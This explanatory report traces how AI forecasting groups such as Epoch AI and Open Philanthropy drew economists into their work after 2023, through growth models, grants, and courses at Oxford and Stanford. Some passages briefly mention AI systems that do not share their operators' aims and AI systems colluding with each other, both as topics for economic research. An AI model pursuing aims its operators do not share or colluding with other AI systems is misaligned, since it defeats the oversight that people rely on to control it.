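# How AI Forecasting Groups Recruited Economists After 2023

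## What AI forecasting groups study and why they need economics

An AI forecasting group is an organisation that devotes much of its work to estimating when artificial intelligence will reach given abilities and what will follow. From about 2024, several of these groups began to hire economists, write papers with academic economists and support meetings on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They included Epoch AI, which collects data on AI systems and uses it to build forecasting models; Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI; the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters; and Open Philanthropy, a funder with its own researchers. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but this report uses its old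 name.

In this report, "economist" means someone with graduate training or an academic post in economics. An economist can join a group's staff, hold an affiliation while working elsewhere, or co-author a paper from outside the group. These are quite different commitments, but they are easy to confuse.

### What the groups produced up to 2023

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on machine learning models, according to its own account, *Making sense of AI*. Their first widely noticed result concerned training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled a dataset of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. A separate line of much larger systems began in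 late 2015 with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and their training compute doubled about every 10 months.

Later in 2022 Epoch AI announced its launch with seven founders, and listed their backgrounds as including economics, machine learning, statistics, forecasting, physics and engineering. It planned to track trends in machine learning and to use methods from economics and statistics to build quantitative models of when transformative AI would arrive. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who had already written on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, was an adviser. The field therefore already had some background in economics, but the founders' biographies mention no graduate degree or academic post in the subject. Tamay Besiroglu's comes closest, listing the economics of computing as a focus.

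Epoch also began working with outside economists early. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, used two computer vision tasks to estimate how deep learning changes the production of new ideas. Nicholas Emery-Xu was in the economics department at the University of California, Los Angeles. Epoch went further into growth theory with *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which gave three reasons why automation might speed up growth about tenfold and weighed nine counterarguments.

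Surveys of experts were the other main product. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 AI researchers whom the group AI Impacts surveyed in autumn 2023. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

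### What this work could not settle

A trend in training compute lasts only as long as somebody pays for it. Suppose a given sum buys twice as much computing every two years, which is roughly Moore's law. For compute to double every 10 months, spending then has to grow by about 60% a year, or tenfold in a little under five years. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the trend of very large systems was "presumably" driven by corporations with bigger training budgets. Whether firms keep raising those budgets depends on what they expect to earn, what capital costs them and what else they could do with the money. Extrapolating from past training runs does not help much in estimating these factors.

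The surveys had a related gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. That is reasonable for learning about the technology, but wages and output depend on adoption. They also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. The 50% date was 2116, nearly 70 years later than for all tasks, though the two events look almost the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility they raise is that some respondents may have had adoption in mind. If so, part of the difference is an economic forecast by people who, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's course.

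That leaves at least three questions for economics: how much firms will invest, how automation affects wages and output, and how quickly research reaches diminishing returns. The last two need a little theory.

### Tasks and substitution

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), covers much of the relevant theory. (Sevilla and colleagues had earlier thanked Anton Korinek, among others, for help with the compute paper.) The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. When it is below 1, the scarcest input limits output.

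For example, in an economy with equal amounts of labour and machines, weighted equally in production, and an elasticity of 0.5, adding machines without limit while keeping labour fixed would at most double output. If machines were perfect substitutes for labour, output would keep growing as machines were added. Trammell and Korinek note that most estimates for labour and capital as a whole put the elasticity well below 1, so more or better machines of the existing kind would not transform growth, and AI would have to change what machines can replace.

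Task-based models describe that change. They treat production as many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation as machines taking over more of them. If the elasticity between tasks is still 0.5 and machines are plentiful, maximum output per worker is 4 units with half the tasks automated and 100 units with 90% automated. Output rises because workers move into the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets five times as much labour, and there are a fifth as many of them to limit output. The wage also rises 25-fold, since labour is still the scarce input.

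If machines also take over the last tenth of tasks, the result for workers reverses. Machines can then replace people everywhere, so the wage drops to the rental price of a machine that does the same work, and labour's share of income heads towards zero as machines accumulate. The numbers come from a toy case in which workers move freely between tasks, and shouldn't be taken literally. But the case shows why "when will AI automate most work?" is a poor question for anyone interested in wages, because the effect on workers at 90% automation can be the opposite of the effect at 100%.

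### How fast research gets harder

Growth theory also has an account of research itself. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research produces new ideas but each further idea takes more research effort. The standard version goes back to the economist Chad Jones in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is:

dA/dt = A^φ L^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive. The exponent λ describes how that rate scales with the number of researchers working at the same time; a value below 1 means that they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how the existing stock affects the search for new ideas. It is positive if old ideas help and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

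Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, A^(φ−1) L^λ. If the number of researchers, L, grows at a rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of ideas stays constant only when it equals λn/(1−φ). At that rate, the rising number of researchers exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

If λ = 0.5, φ = 0 and n = 4%, the formula gives 0.5 × 4% / 1, so the stock of ideas grows 2% a year. This is because, with φ = 0, new ideas arrive in proportion to the square root of the number of researchers, which grows about 2% a year when the number of researchers grows 4%. If the number of researchers stops growing, the same number of ideas arrives each year while the stock keeps getting larger, so the growth rate falls towards zero. A one-off doubling of researchers raises the growth rate for a while before it drifts back to 2%, and leaves the stock of ideas permanently higher than it would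 have been.

In this model, long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately on population. If AI can do the work of L, this is no longer true, because an economy can build or copy researchers, and the number it can afford depends on how productive it already is. New ideas raise output, which can fund more machine researchers, who find more ideas. This loop, rather than demography, then determines the growth rate n. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on the exponents and on the elasticity of substitution, because even if machines do most research tasks, the ones that still need humans can hold back the rest.

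The result therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, showed that research has become much less productive in many fields. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's results imply that the ratio λ/(1−φ) is roughly 0.3, compared with 0.5 in the worked case. But in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu reckoned that the economy-wide estimate rests on effectively three data points, because the series are short and move together. Estimates of one exponent range from 0.02 to 1.44 in the earlier studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*.

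Better statistical methods would only partly help, because the equation's inputs are hard to measure. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) developed new methods for fitting the equation and thanked Jones for comments, but much of the paper is about this measurement problem. For progress in computer chess, for example, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count grows much faster, which makes the same progress look like a poorer return on effort. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research input fitted the data significantly better than a model that left research effort out.

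Philip Trammell raised a more basic doubt, about whether the semi-endogenous model is the right one, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI forecasting read. A rival school of growth theory holds that a steady research effort per product is enough for exponential growth, and that a larger population mostly spreads its researchers over more products. Trammell leans towards the semi-endogenous view but thinks the community has relied on it too heavily, partly because Jones, its main proponent, happens to be interested in AI and existential risk. On one version of the rival view, growth after full automation would still rise without bound, but perhaps slowly. That seems a strong reason to have people who know the whole literature, not only the part that forecasters happened to pick up first.

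### What economists heard from the field

In the podcast interview, Besiroglu said that economics was "dropping the ball" on AI, mainly because economists would not entertain the premise of AI that can broadly replace human workers and preferred their own opinions about the technology to those of AI researchers. The complaint has some force, but deferring to AI researchers is difficult because their estimates of when such AI will arrive shift by seven decades depending on how the question is worded. Besiroglu also granted that economists' scepticism about revolutionary technologies had nearly always been right. The interview gave listeners with a background in economics specific problems to work on: standard production models cope badly with tasks that no human could do before, estimates of the returns to research are poor, and some of the historical population data behind long-run growth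 models dates from the 1970s.

Some economists were already turning to the subject. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is the main US network of academic economists. Its article *The Economics of Transformative AI* reproduces Epoch's chart of training compute and argues that the possible consequences are too significant for economists to ignore.

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, is a much broader invitation to economists. It argues that the existing literature relies too much on labour economics, and it considers which parts of the discipline apply to each risk. Contract theory applies to AI systems that do not share their operators' aims. One known result favours simple linear contracts when an employer does not know what a worker is able to do, but it assumes that the worker can do no severe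 harm, which may not hold for an AI agent. Game theory applies to collusion between AI systems, political economy and tax theory to the concentration of wealth and power, and the economics of liability and insurance to misuse. Growth theory applies near the start of a longer chain in which growth affects inequality, inequality affects how people vote, and votes affect how governments regulate AI companies that are racing each other.

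Little of the work the guide suggests is forecasting. An economist who followed it might well design contracts or study democratic institutions without ever estimating a date or a growth rate. The guide also advises economists to ask people in AI policy and safety what they need before choosing a project.

The two writers also warn that economic forecasts have a "mixed record", and they cite a 2008 column on how well naive forecasts of GDP had done by comparison. They put humility first among the virtues an economist should bring, and they expect some economists to make the risks worse. The record they describe is for ordinary forecasts of ordinary economies. Forecasting groups want to predict an economy unlike any so far, so the warning probably applies even more strongly to them.

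## Open Philanthropy as employer and funder of economists

Open Philanthropy was trying to forecast an economy transformed by AI before Epoch AI existed. It funds causes as different as farm animal welfare and AI safety, and the case for spending heavily on AI risk depends partly on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how much it would change. Between 2020 and 2023, two staff researchers, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, used growth theory to study these questions. Neither came from academic economics. Roodman has a mathematics degree and had been a senior economic adviser at the Gates Foundation, according to The Org's *David Roodman*. Davidson has a master's degree in physics and philosophy, according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson*.

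### A growth curve that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, asked whether the long history of economic growth is any guide to its future. The data were estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They start in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, and end in 2019 at about $74 trillion. The early figures are very rough. Over the whole period, though, growth was faster than exponential, because the growth rate itself rose as the economy got larger. A simple equation with this property is:

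dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is gross world product, and a and b are constants. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and Y becomes infinite at a definite date. On Roodman's fitted line, that date is 2047. The line reaches $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, about 61 times as much. That ratio implies that b is roughly 0.56, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half.

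No economy can be infinite, and Roodman hoped that adding random shocks to the equation would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable. But in the fitted model, starting from 2019, the median date of explosion was still 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of no explosion was 1 in 10^69. That figure doesn't account for the chance that the model has the wrong structure.

Roodman found that the equation was more than curve-fitting, because it is a special case of Robert Solow's standard growth model, provided that the economy can reinvest in everything it uses, including technology. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 unit, and output is 1 unit a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles each of them. Twice the workers, factories and skills double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output is 4. Reinvestment is then four times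 as large, which takes each input from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth does not accelerate like this in Solow's own version, which takes the growth of technology and labour as given, so a richer economy cannot speed them up.

The model fits the last two centuries less well. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the next two data points were also surprisingly high. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

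Roodman concluded that long-run growth is unstable and that, if the old pattern continues, AI is the most plausible route to another explosion. This is a much weaker claim than "the economy will explode in 2047". The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds natural resources that growth uses up, and the same instability can then turn explosion into collapse.

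### Whether economics rules out explosive growth

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked the narrower question of whether economics gives strong reasons to dismiss an estimate that high. World growth is about 3% a year, and if theory showed that it would stay there for the rest of the century, Cotra's estimate would be too high.

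In the most comprehensive survey of economists' forecasts Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the 20th century and did not prompt them to think about advanced AI.

Davidson did not accept Roodman's extrapolation as it stood. The extrapolation relies on a loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. That loop broke in about 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children as they got richer, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady 2% or so a year. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth explains this steady period, as in a semi-endogenous growth model. Population growth is now slowing, so Davidson expected that, without advanced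 AI, economic growth would by default slow as well.

AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, with machines in place of people. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of income, doubling capital while the workforce stays fixed raises output by only 26%. If the extra capital can also do the workers' jobs, doubling capital doubles output, and better technology raises it further. Doubling everything the economy can accumulate, including technology, then more than doubles output, which is the same condition that makes growth accelerate in Roodman's model.

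Davidson put the chance of 30% growth this century at more than 10%. To get this figure, Davidson multiplied a more than 30% chance that capable enough AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be taking about 50 years to double.

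The one-in-three figure seems the less reliable of the two. It has to account for regulation, the extraction of materials, slow physical experiments and everything else that might hold an economy back. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted he had spent very little time on the issue. The report answers the original question more convincingly, since it only had to show that economic theory does not rule out explosive growth.

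Academic economists took part in this work as reviewers. Ben Jones, Chad Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl commented on the report, and Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec and Philip Trammell reviewed drafts in depth, but none of them was a co-author.

### How fast the change would be

Two years later, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take, once AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, before it could automate all of them. Davidson measured the gap in "effective compute", meaning the computation in the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms. It is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute,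 though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible.

If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly what rising human investment alone would achieve, crossing the gap takes eight years. A more careful simulation of that investment, with additional bottlenecks, gave about 12 years. Davidson then modeled AI taking over research tasks as it improved, which sped up the remaining progress and cut the time to about five years. Sampling over the uncertain inputs lowered the median to about three years, with 10% of runs below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5.

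Economic theory therefore had a large effect on the answer. The simulation uses semi-endogenous equations for hardware and software research and a task-based model for automation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* cites a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones among its sources on automation. The drop from 12 years to five comes from this feedback, and its strength depends on the returns to research, which are poorly known. The simulation also leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use. It is best read as an estimate of how fast capabilities could grow under stated assumptions, and is a poor guide to when wages or output would change.

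Staff at Epoch AI wrote the code for the simulation. By then Open Philanthropy had been funding Epoch for a year.

### The economists on the staff

Most of the staff with graduate training in economics arrived after Davidson's 2021 report, and they mainly did other things.

Isabel Juniewicz, who has a master's degree in economics, joined Open Philanthropy in April 2022. The staff page *Isabel Juniewicz*, from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), lists a previous research fellowship at the Forethought Foundation. The foundation promoted academic research on global priorities and was an earlier organisation than today's Forethought. Juniewicz then moved from Open Philanthropy to Epoch AI. The first article on Epoch AI's page *Isabel Juniewicz* is about technology companies' capital spending and came out in February 2026.

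Hazel Browne was an economics PhD student at MIT before joining Open Philanthropy as a research fellow in June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Hazel Browne*. Browne later moved from research into grantmaking, and Coefficient Giving's *Hazel Browne* lists the title of senior program associate in technical AI safety. Because that page uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Browne probably left after November 2025. Browne then returned to research as a fellow at Forethought, according to Forethought's *Hazel Browne*.

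Davidson had also worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute before first publishing an article with Forethought on 1 March 2025. The later papers continue the work on accelerating AI progress. Another in-house researcher, Joe Carlsmith, went to Anthropic, according to a testimonial published by Forethought. Davidson had used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power.

Benjamin Tereick moved to the forecasting programme in August 2023 from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). Tereick has a doctorate in economics and had been an economics research fellow at the institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*. But Tereick's academic work was on how to combine people's judgements and reward accurate forecasts, which is far from growth theory. The job is to fund forecasting and run the funder's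 internal forecasting system.

Matt Clancy, an economist and senior program officer in the separate Abundance and Growth programme, does work less closely connected to AI forecasting. An Open Philanthropy newsletter lists a paper Clancy co-authored in *Science* on whether lower past funding for the US National Institutes of Health would have reduced access to medicine. The paper is about science policy, although how much research funding achieves is also a central question in AI growth models.

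Emily Oehlsen is probably more important for AI spending. She holds an Oxford doctorate in economics and, as president, oversees the whole global catastrophic risks portfolio, according to VoxDev's *Emily Oehlsen*. Open Philanthropy has often employed economists to decide what to fund.

### What the money bought

Epoch AI received most of Open Philanthropy's known funding for the groups covered here. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, including *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, and from the current version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding*.

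| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" on AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| February 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
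| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The date of the $4.1 million grant is uncertain. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, gives February 2025, but an older version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* gives April 2024. The grants total nearly $48 million, more than half of it from 2026, under Open Philanthropy's new name.

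It is impossible to tell how much of this funding paid for economics, because most of it was general support that Epoch could spend as it liked. The first grant's stated purpose was to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI. From 2023, Open Philanthropy added the "subsequent economic impacts" of advanced AI to the description.

Grants specifically for economics were far smaller. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $120,000 for a workshop on the economic and societal impacts of transformative AI, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab helped to organise. It gave Stanford another $165,000 for Philip Trammell to develop a summer course on the economics of transformative AI. The two Stanford grants together come to about 0.6% of the Epoch total. A two-year grant of $1,071,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute was partly for economics. Good Ventures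 describes it as funding a panel of AI experts to forecast capabilities, adoption and economic impacts, among other topics.

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals lists research on the economics of AI among the fields where the funder wants more people. Its hypothetical examples include a conference for economists on transformative AI and a workshop on governing explosive growth driven by AI. The programme is mainly for training, events and other ways of bringing people into a field, so an economist who wanted money to write a paper would mostly have to look elsewhere.

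Open Philanthropy funded outside research while still doing its own, so the dates only loosely fit a shift from doing economic research to paying for it. The first Epoch grant came a year before Davidson's report on takeoff speed. The February 2023 grant paid Epoch for "worldview investigations", Open Philanthropy's term for the sort of work that Cotra and Davidson were still doing in-house. Internal research also continued after Davidson left. In February 2025 Tanae Rao (2025), who has a master's degree in economics, was a research fellow there and described the work as mostly supporting grants in AI safety.

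Open Philanthropy moved from publishing long reports on growth to doing internal research that informs its grants, while Epoch and Forethought took over the public modelling. An early example is *Explosive growth from AI automation*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu set out to build on Davidson's analysis. They thanked Davidson for feedback and acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support.

### One funder behind many groups

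That acknowledgement also illustrates a worry about the field, which is that when one funder supports several groups that cite each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson's case that AI could arrive in time for explosive growth used estimates from Cotra, Carlsmith and an earlier Davidson report, all written at Open Philanthropy. It also used a survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, which ran later rounds of that survey, received $620,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to Good Ventures. Epoch then extended Davidson's argument with Open Philanthropy's money, and Davidson had advised Epoch at its launch while working for Open Philanthropy. Someone who saw all of them taking explosive growth seriously could easily mistake what was largely one line of argument for several independent findings.

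A funder that expects transformative AI will tend to support people who think it worth studying, and those people will tend to read each other, even if nobody distorts a result. Some grantees have been uneasy about relying on one source of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that received about 45% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, wrote in its publication *April 2023* (2023) that it was trying to become more independent.

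In Open Philanthropy's defence, it ran a contest in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists a $50,000 first prize for Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, which Open Philanthropy had not funded. Schukraft called the tournament "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

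I find this fairly good evidence against simple bias, but it does little about dependence.

In December 2022, before it awarded the prize, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research, so a leading source of challenges to Open Philanthropy's views was also its grantee. The prizes totaled $300,000, while Epoch received $6.9 million in April of the same year.

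The groups also have other sources of money. Epoch's older list includes $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah, both in January 2025, and Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* mentions revenue from paid services. These sums are small next to the $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2025.

Open Philanthropy's judgement can affect a group's income even when the money comes from someone else. Forethought said in a funding appeal that it had raised $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy and another adviser to donors, Longview, had evaluated the group and were recommending it to people in their networks.

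Academic economists are a better safeguard, because universities generally pay their salaries. Those who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report could criticise it without risking their jobs, and a $120,000 workshop grant does little to change that. The safeguard is weaker when an economist joins the staff of a group that Open Philanthropy funds.

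## University posts, courses and workshops on transformative AI

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which trained economists for this work, relied on funding from Open Philanthropy. The institute studied how people can do the most good with limited resources, mainly through philosophy and economics. After earlier support in February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000, or about $3.1 million, towards its running costs. Several of the institute's economists later worked with AI forecasting groups, although it had set out to produce academics.

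### Predoctoral posts at Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and soon announced a predoctoral programme, which offered jobs of one or two years to economics graduates who wanted to do a doctorate. The institute said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and careful reasoning, had attracted many young people with undergraduate training in economics, but that few senior economists worked on the questions that interested them. It said a post at Oxford would give these graduates research experience and help them get into leading doctoral programmes. The institute expected to take about two people in the first year.

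According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, fellows in the 2020 round earned between £29,176 and £34,804. They divided their time about equally between assisting an Oxford economist, doing their own research on the institute's agenda, and helping to plan the institute's work. They had desk space in the economics department and could apply to take a graduate course there. Longlisted candidates had to record answers to 20 minutes of questions about their interest in effective altruism and the institute's research, so the institute was selecting for commitment as well as ability. Pay was about 1.5% higher for posts starting in September 2022, according to EconJobMarket's *Pre-Doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*.

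AI was a small part of the Global Priorities Institute's work in economics. The first announcement named microeconomic theory, political economy, discounting and the economics of catastrophic risk as the most promising fields. The 2020 job description added growth theory, but neither list mentioned AI. When the institute closed, it listed more than 40 publications in economics, only five of them under the heading of AI. Two of the five directly concern growth: the review by Trammell and Korinek, and *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which Chad Jones weighed faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Both Trammell and Jones were affiliates of the institute, not staff.

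The programme did what its founders wanted. The institute counts 14 placements of its predoctoral alumni, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics. Only a few alumni have worked with forecasting groups, and that work was more of a by-product.

Thomas Houlden, a former predoctoral fellow, wrote a 2025 paper with Tom Davidson of Forethought and presented research on existential risk and growth at Stanford that summer. Eric Chen, one of the last fellows, also presented at Stanford. Chen had co-written a paper on how to test an AI system that cannot distinguish a test from a real task, a topic closer to contract theory than to forecasting.

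Dan Carey was a fellow at the same time as Chen, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team*. A Daniel Carey now works at Epoch AI and is interested in the economics of transformative AI, according to Epoch AI's *Daniel Carey*. They are probably the same person, but Epoch's two-sentence biography doesn't mention Oxford, so the only evidence is the matching name and field. If they are the same person, Carey is the clearest case of a predoctoral fellow who later joined a forecasting group's staff.

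Senior economists also left for Open Philanthropy. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who supervised the predoctoral fellows and was later acting director, became head of Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation research, which compares the problems its grants might address. Benjamin Tereick also joined Open Philanthropy.

The institute kept trying to expand its work in economics. Its next director, Eva Vivalt, was an economist who took leave from the University of Toronto for the job, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. In November 2023 applications closed for a senior economist to start the following September, with no teaching and at least half of the time free for projects on the institute's agenda, according to the University of Oxford's *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* (2023). The last staff list has two postdoctoral economists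 and three predoctoral fellows but no senior research fellow in economics, so the post probably stayed empty. Scholarships for Oxford's graduate students in economics also stopped after 2023, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Current job openings*.

The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing statement gives no reason.

### Two postdocs at Stanford

By then Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Erik Brynjolfsson directs, had become the main university base for economists working on transformative AI. Two of its postdoctoral researchers already had links to forecasting.

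Philip Trammell came from Oxford with a doctorate in economics and worked with both Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. Trammell mainly studied what would happen if machines could do essentially all work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Philip Trammell*, one question was how far research depends on experiments that must happen one after another. If a discovery takes ten month-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, a million automated researchers would still need ten months unless they found a way to skip some. In the growth equation from the first section, extra researchers always speed up progress, if only by a little. Trammell's question is whether they stop helping at some point.

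According to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell*, Trammell later joined Epoch AI and published a report there in July 2026 on a similar limit, namely how hard it is to divide research among millions of virtual researchers and recombine the results.

Basil Halperin worked at Uber and the investment firm AQR before finishing a doctorate at MIT in 2024, and was due to become an assistant professor at the University of Virginia in autumn 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Basil Halperin*. Halperin, who shared first prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, stayed in academic economics and worked with forecasting groups as an outside collaborator, including on joint papers, while Trammell joined such a group.

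### The 2025 summer course

Zachary Mazlish, a doctoral student in economics at Oxford, was one of Halperin's co-authors on the prize essay. He and Trammell announced a free two-week course at Stanford for August 2025. It was mainly for graduate students in economics, though strong undergraduates and computer scientists could also apply. Trammell had run similar courses in Oxford in 2022 and 2023, which covered economic theory relevant to effective altruism more broadly. The Stanford course extended the parts about AI. It was open to students from any country, and the organisers hoped to cover travel and lodging for some. Open Philanthropy's $165,000 grant helped pay for developing the course.

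The course had 23 lectures of 90 minutes each, according to the Digital Economy Lab's course page. An optional opening weekend reviewed production functions, substitution and the basics of growth. The first week started with task-based models and the evidence for them, then covered machines taking over production, then research, and finally both. The second week began with scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the computation and data used to train it. It then covered finance, AI safety, inequality, the trade-off between growth and existential risk, and governance.

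Trammell gave most of the lectures and Mazlish gave some, with guests including Jones and Brynjolfsson. Anson Ho, a staff member at Epoch AI (Epoch AI, *Anson Ho*), presented growth models built on scaling laws. The reading for the introductory lecture on automating research included Epoch's work on AI-augmented research and two papers Davidson had co-written since leaving Open Philanthropy. The reading on full automation included a third paper by Davidson. The reading lists also included work by Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI to have much smaller effects. Students therefore studied the forecasting groups' models alongside the academic literature, as examples to analyze.

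Of the 48 people who came, 32 were doctoral students in economics or about to start. Another 13 worked in research at a university or think tank, and the others were two undergraduates and a doctoral student in computer science. Most rated the course highly, but they wanted more on how the small effects of AI that economists can measure today connect to the models of full automation, a link that is missing from the research as well as the teaching. They also asked for a session on AI itself, to match the opening review of economics.

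The lab's published feedback covers the teaching but not the students' later jobs. Most of the students would still have been in graduate school in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the course led many of them into this work. The lab did not run the course again that summer.

Economists who could not spend two weeks in California could instead take a remote course of readings and discussion announced by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI. Trammell described it as separate from the California programme and meant for a somewhat wider audience. Its intensive version, the *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track*, was for people with an economics background in academia, government or industry and required no technical knowledge.

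### The Asilomar workshop and the white paper

The course covered a field whose research agenda had begun to take shape at a workshop on the economics of transformative AI, held at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. Brynjolfsson's lab probably helped organise the workshop, and Open Philanthropy's $120,000 grant to Stanford for a workshop on the same subject probably helped pay for it. There seems to be no public programme, so it is unclear who spoke or whether staff from forecasting groups took part.

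The workshop's known product is a November 2024 white paper by Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. They thanked the workshop's participants for suggestions, and Halperin and Trammell for research assistance. The Digital Economy Lab provided the funding. The paper asks 16 questions under eight headings, from growth to the meaning of life without work, and proposes ways to study them.

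The forecasting groups' influence is easiest to see near the beginning of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Its definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy in 2016. One proposed threshold, output growth of at least 30% a year, comes from Davidson's report. To show why the subject is urgent, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users. Its median forecast for the arrival of a general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by the time they wrote.

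The paper also proposes a public dashboard of signs that explosive growth is approaching. It builds on work by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for evidence that computers were replacing labour well enough to cause such growth and mostly found none. One possible sign is the share of income that goes to capital. If capital earns a third of income and machinery per worker rises fourfold, capital's share rises to a half in a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to a ninth, because labour has become the scarce input. A rising share as machines get more plentiful therefore suggests that they can replace people.

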